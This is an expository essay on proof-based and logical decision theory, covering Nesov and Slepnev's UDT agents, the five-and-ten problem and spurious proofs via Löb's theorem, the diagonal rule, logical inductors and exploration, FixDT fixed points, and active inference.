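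*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 LessWrong post, divides an agent into a Simulator that runs pieces of code for a limited number of steps, a Correlator that looks for proofs that two pieces of code return the same result, and an Executive that directs the other two and chooses the action. An agent that follows causal decision theory has no Correlator. However powerful its Simulator is, it can't simulate a copy of itself, because the copy would be trying to simulate it in turn. It therefore assigns probabilities to what the copy will return, treats them as independent of its own choice, and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

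This describes a program that doesn't know its predictor computes the same result. But causal theorists in philosophy recommend taking both boxes even when they know the predictor is certain to be right, so giving them a Correlator wouldn't change their minds.

### Statements the agent makes true

Nesov argues that deciding still has a point even if the result of world2() is already fixed, because the agent usually can't work out the result. It can deduce some facts about the program, but not enough to determine its output.

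The agent normally can't deduce whether a statement about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1", is true, but it can make that statement true by returning 1. This also makes true everything that follows from the statement, including "world2() = 1,000,000".

Nesov uses the term *moral argument* for a proved statement that justifies an action, though it has nothing to do with ethics. For world2(), the moral argument for taking one box is:

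"If agent() = 1, then world2() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000."

The agent returns 1, so only the first half gives us information about the actual output. The second half is true only because its condition is false.

One reader thought the agent would need an extra axiom to get from this argument to the conclusion "agent() = 1". Nesov replied that it doesn't, because its program returns 1 when it finds the argument. The agent acts on the argument without concluding anything about what it will do. Hieronymi drew a similar distinction between deciding whether to go for a walk and predicting that you will. The woman in Hieronymi's example could be certain that she would adopt a child and still have the decision to make, but Slepnev's agent can't prove that it will return 1 and then go on deliberating, because it could use that proof to show that returning 2 leads to any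 utility at all.

Nesov calls this kind of influence *ambient control*. The agent controls the world through any part of it whose behaviour follows from a statement about the agent's decision, such as the predictor's code, rather than from one particular place. The agent has to work out which parts these are.

### The action constant and preference

In a follow-up a month later, Nesov restated the model in formal logic. He starts with axioms that can describe computer programs, such as those of Peano arithmetic, and adds a symbol, A, for the agent's actual action. To define A, he converts the agent's code into a formula w(x), which is true of a number exactly when the code returns that number, and adds w(A) as an axiom.

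Suppose the code returns 1. The agent's axioms then imply w(1) and rule out w(2), so they also imply A = 1. One way to prove this is to retrace the agent's whole computation, but the agent has to act before it can finish such a proof, so it acts without having proved A = 1.

The agent also can't carry out "A" as an instruction. If someone told the walker to do whatever she was going to do, she still wouldn't know whether to pick up her umbrella. The agent needs *action formulas*, which are strings of symbols that it can recognise and act on directly, such as "1" and "2". An expression with the same value as an action formula may not be one itself. In an example from the comments, an agent might pull the second lever on reading "2 + 2" but have no response to "4". To make a decision, the agent finds an action formula with a good moral argument, such as "if A = 1, then the utility is 1,000,000",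 and carries out that formula.

A second symbol, U, stands for the actual utility, a single number that another set of axioms defines. In Newcomb's problem, these axioms describe the code of world2(). Nesov calls this definition the agent's *preference*, though Ramsey and Savage used that word for a comparison between options.

The definition of U contains more information than its value. When the agent takes one box, the code of world2() and the plain statement "U = 1,000,000" give U the same value. But if the agent's preference were the plain statement, the agent would have nothing to control, because U would be 1,000,000 whatever it did. When a reader suggested that a function would capture preference better than a program, Nesov replied that the constant's definition matters, not its value.

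An agent can use any axioms that define a utility, not just a program, so it could have preferences about abstract mathematics. But it can control the utility only if it can prove that different actions lead to different utilities. For example, an agent could want the 10,000th digit of pi to be 7, but it would have no way to act on that preference.

Nesov's agent has to work out its utility function, which decision theorists usually take as given. In Newcomb's problem, it finds a function F with F(1) = 1,000,000 for taking one box and F(2) = 1,000 for taking both. It can't find two functions that disagree about an action, because if it did, it could prove that the action implies a contradiction.

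The agent also can't know in advance how well it will do. Suppose it could prove that U = 1,000,000 while it was still searching. It can also prove that if A = 2, then U = 1,000. Together these imply that A = 2 is false, and so, vacuously, that if A = 2, then U = 5,000,000. The agent would then take both boxes, and U would be 1,000. If its axioms are true, it therefore can't prove the actual result early enough to use it. It can deliberate only while it doesn't know what will happen, which is what an ordinary forecaster tries to find out.

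### How much prediction is left?

The walker's table assigned a utility to getting wet even if she was going to take her umbrella, but Nesov's agent only needs a definition of utility for the actual world. The agent's moral arguments give the value of each option it doesn't take, so nobody has to describe or value counterfactual worlds separately. When the agent takes one box, no consistent world exists in which it takes both and gets 1,000, but the agent can't prove this, so it can reason as though such a world existed.

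Some of Slepnev's readers thought this gave up too much. One argued that counterfactuals aren't mysterious, since they follow from physical laws. For example, if we doubled the temperature of an ideal gas at constant volume, its pressure would double. Another reader had once hoped to define choice this way, by taking the world at the moment of decision and changing only the agent's own choice. But suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Changing only the agent's choice leaves the copy's unchanged, so the agent will always defect. The first reader answered that logical counterfactuals should supplement physical ones, not replace them. People can't read their own source code and can rarely prove what an act will lead to, but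 they know a lot about what would happen if they acted.

Whatever we call them, the agent needs the right conditionals. It isn't enough for them to be true, as another of Slepnev's readers showed. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Instead of looking for proofs, the agent consults a module that assigns a probability of 99% to each of these statements:

- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1.
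- If agent() = 2, then world() = 5.

The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1. If we score the module by how much probability it gives to false statements, it scores almost perfectly, even though the agent got 995 less by following its advice than it would have by returning 1. Accuracy measured this way doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the agent's choice determines which forecasts can be tested. An agent that searches for proofs can do better here by proving from the code of world() that returning 1 leads to 1,000. In other cases, even a valid proof can be *spurious*, meaning that it shows an option has bad consequences, but its conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take that option.

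### Is the world part of the agent?

A reader called Perplexed thought agent() and world() had the wrong names, because agent() only chooses, while world() seems to contain everything else we associate with an agent, including its beliefs and preferences. He suggested calling them something like "decision" and "expected value of decision". Nesov replied that world() is part of the agent, and that its role is to express preference. Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports a related point from Nesov. If a probability function and a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, so can two probability functions, and one can mix these so that it is no longer clear which represents beliefs and which values.

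This explains Nesov's surprising view that formal agents don't get "proper information about the world" from observation. If the description of the world is the agent's preference, and that preference doesn't change, observation can't correct the description. The agent can only learn more about what that description implies. Nesov makes an exception for humans, who don't know exactly what they want.

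Another reader, Will Sawin, objected that people with different experiences choose differently because they learn from them something about how they control the world. Nesov answered that the agent makes one choice regardless of what it observes, and that this choice can be a policy, like the walker's policy of taking an umbrella only if the forecast is rain.

Nesov's answer makes whoever writes the definition responsible for its accuracy. Suppose the designers write world2() with a predictor that computes the same result as the agent, but the machine filling the actual boxes always leaves the large one empty. The agent's proofs about world2() will all be valid, but it will still open an empty box and pass up $1,000. Designers who want the agent to make money have to predict how the actual machine works before they can write a definition that serves their purpose. This is true even if the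 agent cares only about the world its definition describes, just as Garrabrant's theory allows a walker to care only about worlds where it rains.

### What the agent can't prove

Slepnev called his construction "completely impractical". Searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too long even for Newcomb's problem, and in a realistic world the agent couldn't read the whole program. *Embedded Agency* points out, in discussing Emmy, that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

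Will Sawin thought the most pressing question was what to do about complicated worlds in which the agent can't find certain proofs in a reasonable time. One of Slepnev's readers proposed letting the agent make assumptions, so that it would prove statements of the form "if X is true and agent() = 1, then world() = 100" and give more weight to those in which X is short. Slepnev noticed that X could be "false". Anything follows from a false assumption, so the agent could prove that any action leads to any utility, using one of the shortest possible assumptions. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post doubted that the module Dai called "mathematical intuition" could provably work without assumptions that real mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

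Slepnev's model explains how an agent can consider its own options, but leaves it unable to predict similar agents in many games. In a symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, the agent can prove that both will cooperate or both will defect, so it cooperates. But Slepnev thought the method breaks down if the players' payoffs differ slightly. To predict a player like itself, the agent would have to prove that the other player won't find a proof that another action leads to an even better outcome, which again requires proving that their shared axioms are consistent.

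Better predictions wouldn't solve every problem. Slepnev describes a game in which two programs can read each other's code, and each outputs a whole number. If the numbers total at most 10, each program gets its number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. An agent that makes the best response to its opponent's code will output 1 against a program that always outputs 9. It predicts perfectly but gets only a dollar, and anyone who knows how it reasons can exploit it by submitting that program.

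A commenter replied that this depends on why the stubborn program is there. If it would have asked for 9 in any case, the agent does best to take the dollar. If someone sent it because they predicted that the agent would give in, the agent's decision also affects whether it meets that program, and it should take this into account. The commenter admitted he couldn't formalise the argument.

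## What goes wrong when an agent can prove facts about its own action?

If its axioms are true, Slepnev's proof-searching agent can't overvalue an option, because taking that option would make the conclusion of its proof false. But if it undervalues an option, it won't choose that option, so its choice won't contradict the proof.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two programs that can refer to each other's code:

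```
universe():
    if agent() = 10, return 10
    if agent() = 5, return 5

agent():
    for x and y among 0, 5 and 10, search for proofs of
        "if agent() = 5, then universe() = x,
         and if agent() = 10, then universe() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

From the code of universe(), it is easy to prove the statement with x = 5 and y = 10, so we would expect the agent to take the $10. But suppose it finds a proof of this statement instead:

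"If agent() = 5, then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then universe() = 0."

The agent takes the $5 and gets 5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because its condition is false. The proof is valid but spurious, since taking the $10 looks bad only because the agent doesn't take it.

LessWrong's *5-and-10* also gives an informal version. Someone who knows that she always maximises money supposes that she will take the $5. She infers that $5 must be more than $10, and so she takes it. A person would notice that she was using the fact that she chooses well to work out which choice is good. The program's reasoning is circular in the same way but contains no logical error.

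People can also have absurd beliefs about options they reject. If you know you will take the $10, you may be able to imagine taking the $5 only by supposing that you have gone blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does no harm, because you still think taking the $5 would be worse. The program's absurd belief does harm because it is about the better option.

### Why the spurious proof exists

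The existence of such a proof follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. For example, a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", because it could then prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

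To prove the theorem, we construct a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q is provable, then P".

1. Suppose Q is provable. The system can then prove "if Q is provable, then P". By checking the proof of Q, it can also prove that Q is provable. It can therefore prove P.
2. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if Q is provable, then P is provable".
3. We assumed that it can prove "if P is provable, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if Q is provable, then P".
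4. This is equivalent to Q, so the system has proved Q. Q is therefore provable, and P follows.

Let P be the spurious statement about the two bills. If P is provable, an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5, which makes both halves of P true. The agent's proof system can prove this from the two programs, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. The agent will therefore take the $5 whenever its search is long enough, and searching for longer won't correct the mistake.

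This agent is unusual because it takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. We could instead have it look for the shortest proof about both options and take the better one. It would then take the $10 here, because the proof from the code of universe() is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If we replaced universe() with a convoluted program that returned the same results, the agent might find a spurious proof first.

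Slepnev's original agent acts on the highest utility it can prove. It takes the $10 if its limit on proof length allows it to prove that doing so leads to 10, because also proving that it leads to 0 doesn't lower the maximum. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a similar agent that proves lower bounds, such as "if I take one box, I will get at least 1,000,000". Only the bound for the action it takes has to be true. If it has time to prove this bound in Newcomb's problem, it must get at least 1,000,000, which requires taking one box. Neither design helps if the genuine proof is too long to find.

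An enemy can also supply the spurious proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that accepts a proof as input. If the input is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. The enemy's program searches through all proofs until it finds a valid proof that a bad action is best. If such a proof exists, the agent will follow it and make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof does exist. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the general problem first.

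Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing options. An agent that takes an action only after proving that it will yield, say, a utility of at least 7 avoids this problem, because it has to prove a conditional only about the action it takes, so the condition is true. Since realistic agents can rarely find the best option, we might settle for a good enough one. But we would probably still want an agent with a fallback option to switch when it can prove that something else is better, which requires a comparison. If the fallback is the $10, the agent might prove that keeping it leads to a utility of 1, and switch to the $5.

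### The diagonal rule

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) discusses a remedy based on the halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, we could write a program that looked up the prediction about itself and did the opposite. An agent can use the same trick to keep its reasoning from predicting its choice. Before choosing, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take a certain option, and if it can, it takes that option immediately. This *diagonal rule* is also called the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

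If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would then take the $10, so it would have proved something false. If the check is a finite search, the system could also prove, by retracing the computation, that the agent takes the $10, which would make the system inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, the check never finds a proof that an option is impossible, and the agent never has to act on the rule.

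This also rules out the spurious proof. From the code of universe(), the agent can prove "if agent() = 10, then universe() = 10". If it could also prove "if agent() = 10, then universe() = 0", it could conclude that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10 and get 10, so the spurious statement would be false. The agent can no longer show that the statement is true if it is provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

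The agent needs a way to check what it can prove. Nesov's simplest version has a *provability oracle*, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether a statement is provable. Without an oracle, the agent can still keep itself from predicting its decision before making it. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the ordinary proofs that one box leads to 1,000,000 and both boxes to 1,000 have a length of at most L. If an equally short spurious proof showed that one box leads to 0, we could combine it with the ordinary one to prove, in only a few steps more than 2L, that the agent won't take one box. The agent is therefore safe from such spurious proofs if, before it chooses, it applies the diagonal rule to all proofs up to a length slightly greater than 2L.

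### What the rule costs

The designers have to know L to use this version. One reader pointed out that extending the check changes the agent's code, which might make the ordinary proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said the designers need an upper bound on L that still holds after the change.

The rule also makes the agent's behaviour depend heavily on its axioms. According to a comment on Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs*, the rule guarantees that no action can be proved impossible unless the reasoning system is compromised. If the axioms are false and imply that the agent won't jump off a bridge, the rule will make it jump.

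In the online discussion of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant mentions another weakness of the rule. It was designed for systems that prove everything that follows from what they have already proved. A program that produces theorems at random might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply, but the longer statement could still support a spurious proof.

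An agent that blocks predictions about itself must still allow the ones it needs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has to avoid proving "I will cooperate" but still be able to prove "if I cooperate, so will the other player". In a comment, Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each choice the agent might make.

Nesov applies the idea to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is much more powerful than the predictor. An agent that can simulate the predictor learns what is in the opaque box, so it takes both boxes whatever it finds, and the predictor has to leave the opaque box empty. In Nesov's proposed solution, the predictor fills that box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent spends a limited number of steps trying to prove that the predictor expects one-boxing, and takes both boxes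 if it succeeds. This should prevent the agent from learning the prediction before it decides, and might make the agent simple enough to predict. Nesov lists proving that this works as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable, and Nesov answered that he was not offering a complete decision algorithm.

Later versions of proof-based decision theory that use modal logic, which is suited to reasoning about provability, don't need the diagonal rule. But a provable conditional can be a poor guide to what would happen. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Option 1 pays 10 if these axioms are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Option 2 pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if it can prove that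 doing so leads to 10.

The axioms are almost certainly consistent, so option 1 would seem to be worth 10. But the agent can prove that it leads to 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes option 1. It must have found a proof that option 1 leads to 10.
2. The system can also verify that the agent takes option 1, so it can prove that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if the axioms are consistent, so the system can prove its own consistency.
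4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, and option 1 pays 0.

So the agent takes option 2 and gets 5. The argument is valid, but it shows only that this agent would never take option 1 unless arithmetic were inconsistent, which isn't a reason to think option 1 is bad.

*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* includes the objection that spurious proofs are unsurprising, because theorists use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if". On this view, it isn't particularly hard to find another formalism that avoids the five-and-ten problem. The objection seems right about the source of the trouble, but a replacement would also have to let the agent take one box when the predictor's code differs from its own, as the logical "if" did for Nesov's agent.

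### Acts with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its expected utility given that it takes the $10 is undefined (0/0). An ideal Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own code, it knows what it will do. Levi would say that the agent shouldn't assign a probability to its own act while deliberating, but a designer still has to specify how the agent will evaluate its options.

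An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own action can calculate the expected utility of each option, but the calculation can still mislead it. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent is confident that it will turn left. It would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would probably do disastrous things as well. Its expected utility given that it turns right is therefore very low. If the agent turns left only for this reason, it is making a mistake.

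*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that learning from experience may not correct such estimates. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the $10. These bets keep the estimated value of the $10 low, so the agent takes the $5. The market then cancels the bets because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets next time.

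One reader suggested requiring the market to give each action at least a small probability. Another replied that the trader will lose money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10. *Forced exploration* ensures this by making the agent take each action at random with a small probability ε, so that its estimates for rare actions come from experience. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about the others. The rule "if you are too sure what you will do, do something else" prevents such predictions, and is the probabilistic counterpart of the diagonal rule.

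Exploration can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, because some of the actions it tries may be irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores and instead learns from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. But this works only if the rest of the world doesn't respond to what the agent does in those simulations.

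A random act can also have different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read his source code. The interviewer may be unable to predict a random theft, or may not think a single anomaly deserves punishment. The candidate would learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if he decided to steal whenever it was profitable, the interviewer would see this in his code and not hire him.

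*Two Major Obstacles* turns the five-and-ten problem into a version of Newcomb's problem by adding a large reward for being predicted to take the $5. Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time and receives an extra $100 times the predicted probability that it will take the $5. The predictor knows the agent's habits but not when it will explore.

| What the agent usually takes | Predicted probability of taking the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
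| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Whichever option it usually takes, the agent finds that taking the $10 gets it $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and earns about $11 each time, although a habit of taking the $5 would earn about $104. The agent was meant to be evidential, but it reasons like a causal theorist because its experiments are independent of the prediction. Garrabrant likewise thinks that a private source of randomness effectively lets an agent follow causal decision theory.

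### Preferences inside the proof system

In the usual design, a neutral inference system supplies facts and a separate rule uses the agent's preferences to choose an action. *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, which Nesov posted in May 2012, explores what would happen if the inference system made the decision. He calls it a "half-baked idea".

In one version of the usual design, the agent takes action a if it can prove "if A = a, then U = u, and U is at most u", where A and U are its actual action and utility. But if the agent takes a bad action for any reason, the statement is true of that action, with u as the utility the agent actually gets. Anyone who can supply the agent with proofs could therefore persuade it to do anything, whatever it prefers. Since the inference system can override the agent's preferences in this way, Nesov proposes putting the preferences into that system.

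An inference system doesn't act, but we can think of it as deciding which theorems to have. To evaluate a possible theorem S, it assumes that S is provable and works out what would follow. Nesov adds *moral axioms* of the form

[(Prf(S) ⇒ U = u) and U ≤ u] ⇒ S

where Prf(S) means that S is provable. In words, if the provability of S would lead to the highest possible utility, then S is true.

Nesov's example has the same payoffs as the five-and-ten problem. The designers introduce a symbol B that has no meaning of its own, and program the agent to take the $10 if it finds a proof of B and the $5 if it finds a proof of "not B". The system then reasons as follows:

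1. Taking the $10 leads to a utility of 10, taking the $5 leads to 5, and no utility is higher than 10.
2. If B is provable, the agent takes the $10, so U = 10.
3. This is the highest possible utility, so by the moral axiom, B is true.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $10. The system accepts B because of what would result if B were provable, so the agent's preferences help determine what it can prove. But the first two steps are ordinary predictions about the agent and the payoffs. The moral axiom replaces only the rule that turns those predictions into a choice.

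The change blocks the usual way of getting a spurious proof. Under the old design, a proof that the agent will take the $5 implies that "the agent takes the $10" is false, so every conditional that begins with it is true. Nesov's conditionals begin with "it is provable that the agent takes the $10". To show that this is false, the system would have to prove that it can't prove something. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving its own consistency, which a consistent system can't do. It therefore seems less dangerous for the system to predict what the agent will do, although Nesov says there are new obstacles.

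The axioms apply only if the system knows the highest possible utility and how to reach it. Nesov also found that they can undermine one another. Once the system has proved B, it can prove that U = 10. That makes "if 'not B' is provable, then U = 10" true as well, so the moral axiom for "not B" gives a contradiction. He thought this might not matter once the system was certain to get the best result, but the problem can also make decisions harder to reach. Dai's game, in which two copies of a program have to give different answers, has two equally good arrangements. The system might prove that both hold, which is absurd. If it can't predict what its theorems will lead to, it may not prove either of them.

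A reader named Stuart found a more serious flaw. Suppose the system knows that U is at most 10, and we apply the axiom to the false statement 0 = 1.

1. The axiom reduces to "if (Prf(0 = 1) ⇒ U = 10), then 0 = 1".
2. Since 0 = 1 is false, the condition in parentheses must be false. This means that 0 = 1 is provable and that U isn't 10.
3. If 0 = 1 is provable, so is every statement S. The moral axiom for S then reduces to "if U = u, then S".
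4. U must have one of its possible values. If there are finitely many of these, such as 5 and 10, then S follows whichever one is correct.

The system can therefore prove anything, even before the agent acts. Nesov acknowledged in an edit to the post that the axioms don't work as stated and that he wasn't sure what could be saved.

Stuart suggested replacing the axiom with a rule that lets the system infer S only after proving the conditions, so it couldn't argue backwards from the falsehood of S. He wasn't confident that this would work, and a proof of B could still lead to a proof of "not B". Other readers suggested using relevance logic, which restricts when one statement can imply another, or applying the axiom only to meaningless symbols like B.

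Another reader asked why Nesov wanted logical rules about actions. The agent could instead estimate the value of each action, take the one with the highest estimate, and revise that estimate if the result was different. Such an agent doesn't need to prove anything about its own choice. But if its initial estimate for the $10 is too low, it will keep taking the $5 unless something else makes it try the $10.

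## Can a decision be a prediction that makes itself true?

The diagonal rule stops an agent from predicting its own choice. An alternative is to let the prediction serve as the choice, so that the agent takes the $10 because it expects to. This resembles Joyce's view that a person's intention involves a self-fulfilling belief.

In an older LessWrong comment, Nesov asked what makes a self-fulfilling prediction a good one. If only accuracy matters, an agent can predict that it will do something simple, such as sit still, and then do it. Nesov answered that the agent's goals must affect the result too. For example, a pedestrian who considers only the traffic will conclude that a car is about to hit her. If she also considers that she wants to live, she will conclude that she will step aside and the car will pass. Nesov thought the numbers in such a calculation obey the laws of probability but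 aren't predictions, because she does what is best instead of acting at random according to them.

Anyone who wants to build decisions out of predictions therefore has to say where the goal comes in.

### Choosing among fixed points

In Demski's post *FixDT*, an agent uses its goal to choose which prediction to believe. The name comes from Garrabrant and stands for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski begins with magic that works only for people who believe in it, such as the wall in the Harry Potter books that leads to a railway platform. If you want the magic to work, it seems you should believe that it will.

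An agent with an ordinary prior can't follow this advice, because its prior already settles how likely the magic is to work. Demski therefore defines a belief as a function f that takes a probability distribution p and returns f(p), the distribution describing what would happen if the agent held p. An ordinary prior is the special case in which f returns the same distribution for every p. This suits the weather, which stays the same whatever anyone expects.

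The agent then settles on a p that meets two conditions:

- *Epistemic constraint*: p = f(p), so p remains correct after the world has reacted to it. Such a p is a *fixed point*.
- *Instrumental constraint*: no other fixed point has a higher expected utility.

The epistemic constraint prevents the agent from believing something just because the belief would benefit her. If an eccentric offers the walker $1,000 to be certain of rain, she can't accept unless her certainty would make it rain.

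Some functions have no fixed point. Suppose a statement X is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 1/2. Then f(p) is 1 for any p below 1/2 and 0 for any other p, so f(p) never equals p. Demski avoids this by requiring f to be continuous. It may still fall from 1 to 0 very steeply, but it has to pass through the values in between, so it equals p at some point near 1/2. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point in the general case, given some conditions on the space of distributions. The function f represents how the agent thinks the world reacts, so it can be continuous even if the world's actual reaction is not. Demski thinks of continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge.

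These functions can also represent partial beliefs. Suppose one function resets the probability of rain to 0.6 and otherwise changes p as little as possible, while another rules out every world in which the street is wet without rain or dry despite it. We can average them, as a Bayesian averages hypotheses. If p gives some probability to both rain with a wet street and no rain with a dry street, it is a fixed point of the average only when it satisfies both constraints. The weights in the average affect the fixed points only if the functions conflict.

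### A motor that runs on belief

FixDT, as described so far, only selects probabilities, so the agent would still need another rule to turn them into actions. Demski proposes removing the need for that rule by letting the probabilities control the actions directly. For example, a designer could wire a robot's motor to the robot's own probability that the motor will run.

Suppose that when the robot gives this a probability of p, the motor runs with probability

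f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Setting f(p) equal to p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If running the motor is worth 10 to the robot and leaving it off is worth 0, these points have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The robot settles on 1, and the motor runs.

The slope of the curve, 6p − 6p², shows what happens near each fixed point.

| Fixed point | Slope | Effect on nearby probabilities |
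| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | attracts |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | repels |
| 1 | 0 | attracts |

A slope of 1.5 means that a small distance from 1/2 grows by about half each time we apply f. If we start at 0.55, we get 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.92, 0.98 and then 0.999. If we start at 0.45, the values fall toward 0 in the same way.

For this agent, an action is anything in the world that responds to its probabilities, so it doesn't need a list of available actions. Demski says that when he types, his fingers react to what he expects them to type, and he thinks this is no different in kind from a general's troops reacting to where the general expects them to go. Observations are the parts of the world that influence the agent's probabilities. Two agents could cooperate this way. If each believes that the other's probability of cooperating follows its own, they can settle on a fixed point in which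 both probably cooperate, though Demski thinks this is little better than what evidential decision theory already offers.

In FixDT, people can predict themselves perfectly and still be unable to do what they like. The LessWrong post *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests roughly the opposite, and describes weakness of will as a failure to predict oneself. A reader replied that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. For example, suppose Professor Procrastinate writes his review with probability 0.1 + 0.3p when his credence that he will write it is p. The only fixed point is 1/7, so he can predict himself perfectly but has nothing to choose between. More confidence would make him more likely to write the review, but not by enough to make that confidence accurate.

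### Can the agent learn what it controls?

If the designers have to tell the robot how its motor responds, they might as well give it a list of actions. Demski therefore wants the robot to learn from experience how its motor responds, but he doubts that it can.

Forecasters normally correct themselves by comparing their probabilities with what happens. If events they forecast at 90% happen only 80% of the time, they should forecast 80% instead. But if the forecast itself affects how often the events happen, lowering it to 80% could reduce the frequency to 70% or raise it to 100%. The robot would have to find out how the motor responds to each probability, but it observes only whether the motor ran.

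Demski imagines that the robot averages several functions, giving more weight to those that pulled its probability toward what happened. Suppose one of them is the true function, 3p² − 2p³, and the other is p/2, which halves every probability. If the false function has more than a fifth of the total weight, the average has only one fixed point, at 0. The robot settles there and the motor stays off. Both functions return 0 there, so nothing the robot observes can count against the false one.

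With a weight of only 0.1 on the false function, the robot could settle on about 0.94. The motor would then run about 99% of the time. The true function would predict this better and so gain weight. Whether the robot ever discovers that it can turn on its motor therefore depends on the weights it happened to start with.

Attracting fixed points seem easier to learn than repelling ones. If the robot settles on 0.98, the motor runs 99.9% of the time, and the evidence favors functions that pull toward 1. If it settles on 0.52, the motor runs 53% of the time, and the evidence moves it away from 1/2. Demski concludes that an agent might learn the attracting fixed points but probably not the repelling ones. He finds this disappointing because the agent could learn a terrible fixed point and miss a wonderful one. These are his reasons for pessimism, and they don't prove that FixDT can't work.

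### Expecting to succeed

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed, builds the goal into the prediction. The agent expects to succeed and acts to fulfil that expectation.

The idea grew out of *predictive processing*, a theory of perception. Jan Kulveit explains in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that on this theory the brain predicts how strongly each receptor in the eye will respond. It then passes on only the *prediction error*, the difference between the prediction and the signal, instead of processing every signal in full. Active inference uses the same mechanism for action, which Kulveit calls a "bold and theoretically elegant move".

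If you expect to feel your hand on a cup but your hand is in your lap, you can remove the prediction error by revising the expectation or by moving your hand. According to *Action Prevents Error* (Vance, 2017), active inference explains an action by predictions about the body's position and movement, which produce errors that the body removes by moving. The prediction is therefore false when the action begins, and the agent has to keep it instead of correcting it. Vance explores how predictive processing might work without this account of action.

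An agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could shut itself in a dark, silent room, much as Nesov's agent could predict that it would sit still. Active inference avoids this by using some of the agent's expectations to represent what it wants. Friston and his colleagues rank plans by their *expected free energy*, where lower is better. One way to write it is

G = Σ Q(o) × (−ln C(o)) − expected information gain

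Here Q(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows the plan, and C(o) is a fixed probability that expresses how much the agent wants o. The sum is the plan's expected cost. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

For the walker, we can make C(o) proportional to e raised to the utility of o. Her utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet. Under C, her chance of being dry and free is 99.3% before she has considered the weather. The negative natural log of C(o) is then about 10 minus the utility of o, so the plan that minimizes its expected value is the one with the highest expected utility.

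But the information term can change the result. Suppose she can tell whether it rained only from whether she got wet, so she learns nothing about the weather if she takes her umbrella.

| Credence in rain | Plan | Expected utility | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | Take umbrella | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | Leave umbrella | 4 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
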